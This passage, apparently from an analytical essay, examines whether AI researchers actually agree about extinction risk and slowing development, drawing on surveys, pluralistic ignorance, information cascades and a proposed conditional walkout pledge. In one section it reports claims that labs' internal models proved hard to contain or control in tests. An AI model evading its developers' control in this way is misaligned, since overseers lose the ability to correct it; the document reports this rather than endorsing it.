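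The surveys described earlier offer only a rough check. The median industry researcher in AI Impacts' survey and the median OpenAI respondent in Bensinger's both put the risk at 5% or more, but the industry researchers didn't necessarily work at leading labs, and the OpenAI respondents worked on long-term risks from AI. These results make it quite likely that a large share of lab staff think AI could kill everyone at some point. It is unknown whether most of them do, or whether most would accept Coxon's deadline.

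#### The people who disagreed

Many of Coxon's critics did not address whether the people building AI fear it. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that a top Pentagon official rejected the claim that AI could threaten humanity, but lab staff may still believe it. Philip Ball complained that the industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else, which is consistent with Coxon's account of what people in the industry think. A Fortune reporter (2026) complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

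A more relevant suspicion is that the fear is marketing, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Coxon's post and Thomas's reply both deny this. Their denials prove little, but the marketing theory fits poorly with a man who resigned and accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly. The theory is more plausible for a company's official statements than for its staff's private conversations.

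Evidence from the employees who didn't reply would help test Coxon's claim. If a few dozen engineers from different teams said they rarely heard anyone express such fears, that would count against it much more than a government official's opinion of the technology.

### Executives who call for a slowdown

Heads of AI companies have also called for a slower pace, usually with conditions. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly urged the industry to slow down. Company leaders wanted a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing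 too fast*, 2026).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more specific, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Taken literally, this allows OpenAI to continue at maximum speed for a while. Three days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a leap towards AGI. But it had also acted on its caution by pausing parts of its development of new models after the break-in at Hugging Face.

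The executives could sincerely want a slowdown and still race. Suppose a company's leaders most want every developer to slow down, would accept everyone racing as second best, and least want to slow down alone while rivals pull ahead. They will race as long as the others do, and they will also ask governments to slow everyone down. A company that prefers to race might make the same request, because it sounds responsible and governments seem unlikely to grant it. We therefore can't tell from the request alone whether a company wants a slowdown.

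Lobbying is a better clue to what companies want than their public statements, because they can do it out of public view. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote that technology companies have a long history of announcing one position and paying lobbyists to promote the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. An audit requirement is different from a slowdown, and a company could oppose a badly written bill in good faith. But leaders are less convincing when they ask governments for restraints on AI and then resist one of the milder ones.

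Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that America can't pause because China won't, and President Trump also opposed a slowdown. Both disagreed with the executives about policy but didn't question what the executives believed.

These calls show that some of the most powerful people in the industry support a coordinated slowdown, at least in public, but not that their employees do or that the executives would slow their own companies first.

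### "Many employees"

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests.

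A claim that "many" employees are worried is hard to check. Fifty worried people would be a lot for a reporter to interview, but they are only 1% of a staff of 5,000. A reporter with good sources can learn that a belief exists and that people inside the company are arguing about it, but can't easily learn how common it is, because people who contact journalists or agree to speak to them often have something they want the public to know.

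The employees' opinion was also narrower than a wish to see AI slowed. Someone can think a particular model is too dangerous to release and still want the company to keep building better ones. Axios reported that some insiders thought the problems were fixable while others wanted training to stop, and that employees were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Keeping a model internal wouldn't necessarily slow progress, since the company could use it to speed up its own research.

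The companies' replies partly support the report. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Neither company said in its reply how many employees are worried.

### What surveys find about the pace of AI

The traceable surveys found no majority for a slower pace among AI researchers in general, though they are two to three years old.

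| Group | When asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | Oct 2023 | Which pace over the next five years would make you most optimistic about humanity's future? | Slower 35%, current 27%, faster 38% |
| AI researchers, UCL survey | June–July 2024 | Should we develop AI as fast as possible? | Against about 40%, for 29% |
| Alignment researchers, AE Studio survey | Spring 2024 | Should AI development pause or slow dramatically? | For over 60% |
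| US public, AP-NORC poll | Published Oct 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

(The wordings in the table are shortened.)

The AI Impacts result and the UCL result, which Tech Brew reported, don't necessarily conflict, because the questions were different. AI Impacts' question measured preferences against the current pace, and slightly more researchers preferred a faster pace than a slower one. UCL's question was about going "as fast as possible", which respondents opposed by four to three. A researcher who was happy with the pace of 2024, or wanted AI to advance only a little faster, could also oppose going that fast. Since 62% in AI Impacts' survey preferred the current pace or a slower one, UCL's 40% against maximum speed isn't a sign that researchers had become more cautious.

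AI Impacts also didn't ask whether anyone should do anything about the pace. Someone might feel most optimistic about slower progress but oppose every realistic policy for achieving it, for example because they expect governments to enforce such policies badly. A researcher could also hope for fast progress but still want governments to be able to slow it, and could have signed *Pacing the Frontier* on that basis.

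The clear majority for a slowdown in AE Studio's survey came from alignment researchers, whose views differ from those of the field as a whole. A campaigner who quotes it as the opinion of "AI researchers" is wrong, because fewer than half of respondents to the broader surveys supported a slowdown.

O'Donovan and colleagues designed the UCL survey partly to find out whether technology companies' priorities represent researchers' opinions. But the respondents to the UCL and AI Impacts surveys were not mainly lab staff, so using either survey to confirm or refute the July statement means comparing different groups at different times.

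The public seems more united than researchers were. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, eight times as many Americans thought AI was moving too fast as thought it was moving too slowly. But the poll took place in 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, so the gap between the public and researchers could come from the timing as much as from a difference in expertise.

In a survey that Sandle covered in early November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey's original report can't be traced, so it is unclear whom the organisers asked, how many answered and what the question was. The result can't support any conclusion here, because without those details nobody can tell whether opinion has shifted or a more worried group replied.

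A new survey might still not find agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks they see and how to address them, and predicts contradictory answers with no clear majority. At the October 2026 safety event that Conitzer attended, most people considered recursive self-improvement the most urgent problem and viewed it unfavourably. But a safety organisation hosted the event, so its guests were a poor sample of the people building AI.

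*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a plan posted on an online forum, proposes a survey of researchers at the leading labs, followed by a conditional pledge to walk out. Signers would not have to leave until an agreed condition was met, so no one would give up a job alone. The suggested companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. An anonymous survey with a high response rate would show how many staff want a slowdown, and the pledge would show how many want one enough to risk their jobs.

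## How accurately researchers judge their colleagues' opinions

Someone who wrongly claims that experts agree may sincerely believe it. In one of the posts that Zeteo collected after Coxon resigned, Drake Thomas expected that many colleagues across the industry would, like him, give up their shares for a slightly better chance of survival. Like everyone in a field, he had to estimate his colleagues' opinions from what he had seen and heard, and psychologists have found that people often misjudge what others think.

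### Pluralistic ignorance and the false consensus effect

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. In the classic example, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton University students how comfortable they felt about drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student felt. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that re-creates psychology experiments with AI agents, summarises three of their studies, with 468 participants in total. Students rated themselves as less comfortable than they believed other students were. If they rated themselves honestly, they must have overestimated the average student's comfort, which is just the average of everyone's own. Presumably they saw one another drinking at parties but didn't hear one another's doubts. Students who believed their views differed from those of other students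 also tended to be less willing to act on their opinions and to feel more alienated.

The false consensus effect is people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their view. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House demonstrated it in 1977. In one experiment, they asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought about 60% of other students would agree too, while those who refused thought only about a third would, so at least one group was wrong.

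### How to measure the error

Survey organisers can measure how accurately researchers judge their colleagues' opinions by asking each respondent whether they agree with a statement and what share of their colleagues they think agree. The average error is the mean estimate minus the true share.

Suppose 100 researchers consider the statement that current methods will keep superhuman AI safe. Thirty agree and guess, on average, that 65% of the group does. The other 70 disagree but guess, on average, that 55% of the group agrees.

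Mean estimate = (30 × 65% + 70 × 55%) ÷ 100 = 58%

Gap = 58% − 30% = +28 percentage points

The 30 supporters show the false consensus effect, because they think their view is more than twice as popular as it is. The 70 opponents are a large majority but believe they are in a minority, which is pluralistic ignorance. If a supporter announced that most researchers trusted current methods, even the opponents would probably believe it.

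A large gap can appear even when people don't firmly believe something false. Respondents who have no idea what their colleagues think will probably guess about 50%, which is 33 points too high if 17% hold the opinion but about right if half do. The "true share" is also only the share among people who took the survey. If they don't represent the wider field, the survey can show a gap even though everyone judged the field correctly.

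### The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest use of this method in AI, though it is now more than four years old. It surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In that survey, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war. The organisers borrowed the method from the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that the received wisdom in a field may reflect only "what most people think most people think".

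In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey. Michael and colleagues analysed the 327 who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met that condition. Respondents agreed or disagreed with 32 statements, with no neutral option, and then predicted what share would agree by choosing one of five ranges, such as 20–40%. Michael and colleagues calculated the mean prediction using the midpoint of each range.

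| Statement (shortened) | Mean prediction | Actual share | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% | +30 |
| Better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems of current systems | 47% | 25% | +22 |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 49% | 51% | −2 |
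| It is unethical to release a system that people can easily use to do harm | 57% | 59% | −2 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% | −14 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% | −23 |
| NLP researchers should draw more on related sciences | 53% | 82% | −29 |

Respondents misjudged their colleagues most on scaling. They were asked about a very strong statement, that larger versions of established techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve any important real-world problem in NLP. Respondents expected the field to be split almost evenly, but five out of six of those who took a side disagreed. A researcher who wrote in 2022 that the field had accepted scaling as the answer would have been wrong, though many colleagues would have found the claim believable.

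Chance can't explain a gap this large, because the margin of error for the 17% is only about 4 points. Differences in who responded probably don't explain it either. If the true share in the field were 47%, researchers who accepted the statement would need to have been only about a quarter as likely to respond as those who rejected it.

Respondents judged their colleagues' opinions accurately on the questions closest to alignment. 58% agreed that NLP researchers should make understanding AGI and its risks a significant priority, and respondents correctly predicted that the field was divided about this.

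The survey closed five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its results shouldn't be used as evidence of what NLP researchers think about scaling today.

#### What could have caused the gaps

Michael and colleagues suggest that some of the gaps could come from respondents guessing near 50% when they were unsure. This fits most of the table, where the predictions are closer to 50% than the actual shares are. It can't explain everything, because such guesses would still put the opinions in the right order of popularity, and respondents got the order wrong. About half agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems, but the mean prediction was below 40%, which was lower than the prediction for the strong claim about scaling. The view about linguistic structure was actually about three times as popular as the scaling claim.

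Researchers may also misjudge their colleagues' opinions because some opinions get more attention than others. About three quarters of respondents used Twitter for research, and 37% had heard about the survey there. A few enthusiasts who post every day can make an opinion look common, especially if those who disagree don't reply.

Researchers may also infer beliefs from the work they see. Samuel Bowman, one of the survey's organisers, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that when he checked results teams had submitted to a leaderboard, he increasingly saw old or simple ideas scaled up. Julian Michael, the survey's lead author, remembered the work becoming "a scaling game" that he didn't find inherently interesting. People can scale up a model to win without thinking that scaling will solve everything, but someone watching that leaderboard could easily have concluded that the field believed in scaling.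 The students at Princeton may have made a similar mistake if they assumed that classmates who drank were comfortable with drinking.

Respondents who were more confident in their predictions were not more accurate. The 5% who were completely confident had the largest average error, 20.9 points, and those who were only slightly confident had the smallest, 18.5. The difference is small and the completely confident group had only about 16 people, but the results give no reason to trust someone more because they sound certain about what the field thinks.

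### What alignment researchers got right and wrong about one another

In AE Studio's 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, respondents gave their own opinion of each statement and then said whether "the alignment research community as a whole" believed it.

| Subject | What respondents thought the community believed | What they answered themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Most promising research | Testing models and interpretability first, theory last | Much the same order |
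| AGI within five years | Most expect it | Most don't expect it |
| Alignment research and work on making AI more capable | Incompatible | Compatible |
| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Pessimistic | Clearly more optimistic than predicted |
| Making alignment research more multidisciplinary | Lukewarm | More than 55% in favour |

Berg and colleagues called respondents' accuracy about research directions impressive. They likened the errors to the false consensus effect, in which people assume that others share their views, but the AGI result looks more like pluralistic ignorance. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years but thought that their colleagues did.

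The size of these errors is hard to judge because respondents didn't estimate a percentage. Someone who "somewhat agrees" that the community expects AGI within five years might think that 55% of colleagues expect it, or 80%, so there is no way to calculate how far that answer is from the true percentage.

The version of the survey on the company's website also attributes one figure to the wrong group. That version covers only alignment researchers, and it reports that respondents overestimated how much their community values high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5. In its original post, AE Studio gave that factor for a parallel survey of about 250 members of the effective altruism movement and said the error was less dramatic among alignment researchers.

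The parallel survey also shows that it can be hard to tell whether respondents misjudged their peers or were an unusual sample. Only about 25% of the effective altruists agreed that causes concerned with the long-term future should be the movement's main focus, but they predicted that more than 40% would. A commenter who had helped to survey the movement in 2020 objected that highly engaged members do prioritise those causes. AE Studio replied that nearly all its respondents were highly engaged, but acknowledged that the respondents' predictions were closer to the 2020 results than their own answers were. The respondents may have judged the movement accurately but been unrepresentative of it.

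#### Whether a small field knows itself better

Alignment researchers have some advantages over NLP researchers in judging their colleagues' opinions. There are far fewer of them, and many read the same forums, where they can see which arguments get votes and who objects. They can also see which research directions attract people and money. Beliefs about when AGI will arrive are less visible, and the people who write about them most may be those who expect it soonest. This could explain why AE Studio's respondents were right about their colleagues' views on research directions but wrong about when their colleagues expect AGI.

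The two surveys can't show that researchers in alignment, the smaller field, judge their colleagues' opinions more accurately than NLP researchers do. AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents through LessWrong, so forum readers were predicting the opinions of other forum readers. Alignment researchers who never visit the site might have predicted less accurately, and their own answers might have changed the result. Ranking research directions is also easier than estimating how many people agree with a statement. When Michael and colleagues asked NLP researchers to rank four likely sources of major advances by popularity, the predictions were also roughly right, apart from one large mistake. The most popular answer was new ways of formulating problems and tasks, which 33% chose, but only 12% predicted it would come first.

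Some evidence suggests that people in AI safety also misjudge their own field. Euan McLean interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition to the standard views than expected. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* reports that many people the organisers talked to had "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stands, so some of them must have been wrong.

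Researchers may misjudge their colleagues' opinions because they know their own circle much better than the rest of the field. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* listed five groups that he thought the Summit's usual circle didn't represent well, including academic machine learning researchers, supporters of a pause and people at Anthropic. Someone who judges one group's opinions almost perfectly could still be badly wrong about the whole field.

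### Recent evidence

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare what AI researchers think about alignment or extinction risk with what they believe their colleagues think. The published Summit results contain only attendees' own views, and CaML's polls asked only for respondents' own. LEAP's experts did predict how their panel would vote on how fast AI had progressed, but that vote won't happen until 2030.

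The closest recent study, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), concerns computer systems capable of subjective experience rather than AI alignment. In February and March 2025, 67 experts each estimated the chance that such systems would exist by 2040, then predicted the median answer in their own group of experts. Part of their payment depended on how accurately they predicted this median, which gave them a reason to think carefully.

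| Group | Number of people | Mean prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |

The AI experts thought their colleagues were considerably more sceptical than they were. Caviola and Saad offer several explanations. Participants may have believed they had insights their colleagues lacked, or social pressure may keep people from saying that digital minds could come soon. The survey may also have attracted people who expect digital minds early, and participants may not have allowed for this. With only 18 people in the group, replacing a few participants could have changed the median substantially.

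The AI experts underestimated support for a bold view, whereas NLP researchers overestimated support for scaling and alignment researchers overestimated how many colleagues expected AGI soon. Researchers may overestimate support for a bold opinion when its supporters are vocal and underestimate it when they keep quiet. Those who fear extinction could be either, so these studies don't show whether researchers overestimate or underestimate how many of their colleagues share that fear. AI Impacts could find out by adding one question to its next survey: "What percentage of respondents will put this risk at 10% or more?"

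### Private opinions and public statements

Researchers can judge their colleagues' opinions only by what they hear, and colleagues may say different things in public and in private. Coxon, for example, claims that senior people at the labs tone down their fears for the press. If he is right, anyone who relies on interviews will underestimate how worried these people are. Their close colleagues may judge them much better, since Coxon says he heard these fears himself.

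Employers give staff a reason to be careful about what they say in public. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, but the comments under it still carry a notice that the signers were speaking in a personal capacity.

Reputation can matter even when nobody's job is at risk. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, where Bensinger published his 2021 findings, recalled giving survey answers of 65% while expecting reputable effective altruists to give only 10%. The commenter worried about making themselves or the community look weird, but gave their true estimates because they thought the survey was anonymous. They may have been less unusual than they feared, since the median answer to one of Bensinger's questions was 30%.

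The pressure can also work in the opposite direction. At a safety organisation, an employee who has come to think the risk is tiny might keep quiet because colleagues have built their careers on reducing it. In a university department, a researcher who is worried about the risk might say nothing. If both stay silent, each workplace will look more united than it is, and people who sincerely describe "what everyone here thinks" will be wrong.

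### Common knowledge

Publishing a survey can correct researchers' mistakes about their colleagues' opinions, but whether they then act differently may depend on what they think others have learned from it. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Suppose 70 of a lab's 100 researchers want a way to slow AI development, but each of them thinks only 30 do. The lab emails every researcher the true figure without saying who else has received it. All 70 now know they are in the majority, but they may all stay silent because each assumes the others still think they are in a minority and won't speak up. If the lab announces the figure at a meeting that everyone attends, each researcher can see that the others have heard it too.

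John Schulman wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the world may need coordination mechanisms once AI speeds up its own development. He also wanted the labs to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government got involved. Many signers had probably thought for some time that the labs might need to coordinate. After they signed, a researcher at OpenAI could see that senior people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had endorsed the same request, and knew that those people could see OpenAI's signatures too. This matters because a company that would slow down only if its rivals did needs some reason to think they might.

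Disagreement can also become common knowledge. Michael and colleagues pointed out that NLP researchers already knew AGI was controversial, and that publishing the survey let the researchers "know that we know". An author who had read the results could no longer expect colleagues to accept either side's view of AGI without an argument.

A public letter makes only the signers' support common knowledge, whereas a published survey also counts the people who disagree.

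## How false consensus claims distort strategy and priorities

People use expert agreement as a shortcut. Most drivers cross a bridge without checking the engineers' calculations because they assume other engineers would have objected if the numbers were wrong. A funder or legislator who does the same in AI alignment may be relying on an agreement that doesn't exist. How much damage a false claim of consensus can do depends partly on how strong the evidence from a real consensus would be, and even real agreement is sometimes weak evidence.

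### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that experts' agreement gives us a reason to believe something only if shared knowledge is the best explanation of why they agree. They might also agree through luck, a shared bias, or a decision to present a united front. Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together:

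- Social calibration: the experts use the same standards of evidence and the same basic concepts.
- Apparent consilience of evidence: different kinds of evidence seem to support the view, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence that seems to contradict it.
- Social diversity: the people who agree differ in background, interests and funding.

An agreement can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. If it fails them, the agreed view may still be true, but the agreement gives outsiders no extra reason to believe it.

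To show why diversity matters as well as evidence, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Studies of several kinds support this view, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped fund all of them. The companies' money then explains the agreement better than knowledge does, even though the data hasn't changed.

Opinions about AI risk do badly on social calibration. Katja Grace doesn't know which catastrophes AI Impacts' respondents had in mind, and many AI researchers have barely heard of the main arguments. Miller discusses the philosopher Steve Fuller's view that agreement in a poll is typically "accidental", because each respondent may understand the question differently and the pollster can change the result by rewording it. The framing effects in AI surveys are a good example of how rewording changes results.

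It is also unclear whose agreement should count. In the forum exchange *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus*, one participant answers no and says AI risk isn't a field of study in the way climate science is. Technical AI researchers may be the best available experts, but their job is to make progress on particular problems, not to forecast where the whole field is going or what effects it will have.

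Alignment researchers know the arguments better, but there are fewer of them and many read the same forums. The blog Vridar (2025) quotes a rule of thumb that an agreement is usually large enough if it includes hundreds of people in different places, institutions and professions. If only a handful of experts understand a subject, they may well be right, but outsiders have to follow their reasoning rather than rely on how many of them agree.

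### How much ten opinions are worth

Suppose ten experts each judge a yes-or-no question, each has a 70% chance of being right, and we start with no idea of the answer. If they judge independently and all say yes, the odds that they are right are

(0.7 ÷ 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800 to 1.

If seven of them simply repeated what the other three thought, we have only three independent judgements, and the odds are

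(0.7 ÷ 0.3)³ ≈ 13 to 1.

This is still fairly good evidence, but the chance that they are wrong has risen from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 14.

Both calculations assume that only the evidence could have made the experts agree. Suppose there was a 5% chance that something else, such as a shared funder or blind spot, would make all ten say yes regardless of the truth. Without that influence, all ten would be right only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Unanimity based on the evidence alone is so rare here that the other explanation becomes very plausible, and the odds fall from 4,800 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1.

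Most experts neither form their views independently nor simply copy their colleagues. Someone who hears a colleague's argument, thinks it through and accepts it adds some support for it. Miller also points out that members of a large research community can divide up the work and rely on one another's results, so their shared conclusion may be better than any of them could have reached alone.

#### Information cascades

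In an information cascade, it makes sense for people to follow earlier choices whatever their own evidence suggests. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a simple model. People choose in turn between two options, one of which is right. Each has private evidence that points to the right option with probability p, and can see what earlier people chose but not why.

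Ann goes first and follows her evidence. Bob can work out what Ann's evidence was. If his own agrees with it, he makes the same choice, and if it conflicts, he tosses a coin. Suppose Ann and Bob choose the same option and Carol's evidence points the other way. Her evidence cancels out Ann's, but Bob's probably agreed with Ann's, so Carol should copy them. Everyone after Carol is in the same position and copies too, and nobody else's evidence ever becomes public. The probability that the whole group settles on the right option is

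p(p + 1) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)].

If one person working alone has a 70% chance of being right, a group whose members see one another's choices but not their evidence has about a 75% chance. Even if a thousand people agreed, the odds that they were right would be only about 3 to 1. If they had also shared their evidence, they would almost certainly have reached the right answer.

A respected first mover makes this worse. If Ann goes first and everyone knows that her evidence is even slightly better than theirs, they all copy her, and the group acts only on what she knew. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, so the junior judges could not copy the senior ones.

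AI researchers publish their reasons, so they are unlikely to be in a cascade this complete. In the model, cascades usually disappear if people can choose from a continuous range, because a small difference in someone's evidence then produces a small difference in their answer. A researcher who writes "7%" in a private survey reveals more than one who only chooses whether to sign a letter, especially if famous colleagues signed first.

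### Crowding into an agreed direction

Suppose two well-known researchers choose to work on interpretability, and a funder announces that the field has settled on it. A student who privately prefers another approach might sensibly follow them, and the next student then sees three people working on it instead of two. After a few years, the number of interpretability researchers looks like strong evidence that interpretability is the best direction, although most of them followed others rather than their own judgement.

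No study seems to show that false consensus claims have distorted strategy or priorities in alignment research. The best evidence that they can comes from an experiment, described by Bikhchandani and colleagues, in which people could see which songs earlier visitors to an online music market had downloaded. When the experimenters ran several such markets separately, the popularity rankings correlated only very weakly, which means that much of a song's success depended on who happened to come first.

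Many alignment researchers look for neglected work. The Summit's attendees, for instance, leaned towards spending more on dangers that get less attention. A false claim that everyone already works on interpretability could therefore leave it with too few people.

CaML ran its polls partly to guide its own research. It found that 89% of the forum readers it polled wanted developers to promote compassion in AI, took this as support for its core mission, and said it now needed to show AI companies how to do it. CaML called for more rigorous surveys, but a funder who treated the 89% as the view of "alignment researchers" could allocate money based on a consensus that nobody had established.

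Critics quoted in Scientific American claim that concern about extinction has already drawn attention away from problems such as labour rights. Political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and his colleagues tested a similar claim and found that stories about existential risk from AI did not distract people from its immediate harms. Nathalie Huber of the University of Zurich quotes one of them, Emma Hoes, as saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The result undermines the critics' claim about the public's attention, but funders might behave differently because a grant for one project leaves less money for another.

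### Objections that nobody examines

For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A few researchers argued that bacteria did, but they had little status, and a 1954 paper by Palmer, a prominent scientist, seemed to refute them. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies were selling antacids that patients took for years, so they had no interest in a cure that patients would take once. As Miller recounts, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria in 1984 and then took antibiotics to cure himself. He and Robin Warren won the 2005 Nobel Prize for their work.

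In the ulcer case, several separate influences happened to favour the same wrong answer, so the consensus could look broad without being well founded. Real agreement can protect a mistake, and a false claim of agreement could do the same if people believed it. For example, anyone who believed Oren Etzioni's 2016 headline had little reason to read Nick Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence, though nobody has measured how many readers it put off.

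Reopening every question would also be a mistake. Miller mentions the few scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS. Doctors treat the matter as settled, and their patients are much better off for it. People usually have to examine the evidence to tell whether a dissenter is more like Marshall or more like those scientists, though they had hoped to rely on the consensus instead.

### Waiting for colleagues to move

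A group can fail to act even when nearly everyone in it would support the action. In an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, 100 researchers are each willing to sign a request for slower AI development once enough colleagues have signed. One would sign first, one would sign after seeing one signature, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up signing. But if the researcher who needed to see one signature instead needs to see two, the first researcher signs and nobody follows. A reporter who found one signature in a lab of 100 might conclude that the other 99 people were content, though only one person's willingness had changed, and only slightly. Pluralistic ignorance can also keep people from signing, because researchers who underestimate how many colleagues agree with them may wait for support that already exists.

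*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge for this kind of situation. Each signer would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees from each leading lab signed. They could take leave, strike, or come to work but do only safety research. Organisers would check where signers worked but keep their names secret unless the condition was met. They would publish a running count for each lab without naming the lab, such as 27 at one, 98 at another and 125 at a third. Researchers who thought they were alone could see how many others had signed without exposing themselves.

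Requiring N signatures at every lab means that staff at one unconcerned lab could block everyone else. If N were 50, the counts in that example would not trigger a stoppage, even though 250 people had signed.

A failed pledge would also be easy to misread. The author suggests that it would weaken the case for industry self-regulation by showing that researchers are reluctant to act. But someone could cite it as proof that they aren't worried. Even worried researchers might not join, for example because their names could leak. In the United States, those on some work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. Chinese researchers might face worse than unemployment. Others might doubt that a stoppage would achieve much. One commenter estimated that less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to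 join.

The pledge is still only a proposal, which its author has offered to anyone willing to run it. The author hypothesizes that researchers keep working partly because they feel powerless to change anything alone. Feeling powerless is different from underestimating how many colleagues agree, since a researcher might know that most of the lab is worried and still see no point in leaving first. Nobody has yet shown that mistaken beliefs about colleagues, rather than accurate ones, keep lab staff from acting.

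### Governments that hear the wrong thing

A government can make a mistake by delaying because it hears that experts disagree, or by acting on a consensus that doesn't exist. The 2024 dispute over California's SB 1047 may be an example of the first mistake. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut the models down. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, who are also among the best-known AI researchers, opposed it. Each side could truthfully tell legislators that leading experts agreed with it, but neither side's list of supporters showed what most AI researchers thought.

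The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He asked Li and other experts to help develop an alternative, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that focuses on transparency.

The split among famous researchers may have made the veto easier. But technology companies had lobbied hard against the bill, and Newsom's stated objection was to its design, so the case doesn't show that a claim of expert disagreement delayed regulation. It is a better example of people confusing disagreement about the bill with disagreement about catastrophic risks. Li argued mainly that the bill would harm university research and developers who share their models openly, and someone can believe that while taking catastrophic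 risks seriously.

The second kind of mistake has a clearer precedent, at least in experts' advice to the government. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, a consensus statement that leading geneticists had drafted. Miller, drawing on work by John Beatty, writes that it masked major disagreements among them about safe levels of exposure. The geneticists presented a united front because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on radiation safety, and because they thought the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty. Officials who used the report to set a limit would have been relying on agreement that didn't exist, though this doesn't prove that any particular limit was wrong.

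Something similar could happen with AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that governments signing a future treaty would treat AI risk as comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s. One of its reasons is that "a plurality of leading figures in AI" from the United States and China signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. A list of signatures can't establish a plurality. The claim is only an assumption in an academic paper, but a diplomat could easily repeat it as a finding.

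The paper also considers letting a council of experts decide when it is safe to relax a treaty's limits. It warns that companies with money at stake would work to meet any condition for relaxing them, whether or not the danger had passed, while others might try to keep the limits in place after AI had become safe. If the decision depended on expert consensus, the companies would have a reason to exaggerate agreement that AI was safe, and those who wanted to keep the limits would have a reason to exaggerate dissent.

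### Denying an agreement that exists

Tobacco companies profited from exaggerating scientific disagreement about smoking. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, but the industry kept telling the public that the science was unsettled. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". It was enough for the companies to persuade smokers that scientists were still arguing, even if they couldn't persuade them that cigarettes were safe.

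Organised opponents of climate laws used the same method. They tried to weaken public support by making people believe that climate scientists widely disagreed, according to research cited in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions* (Ding, Maibach and colleagues, 2011). In fact, 97% to 99.9% of the peer-reviewed literature accepts that humans are changing the climate.

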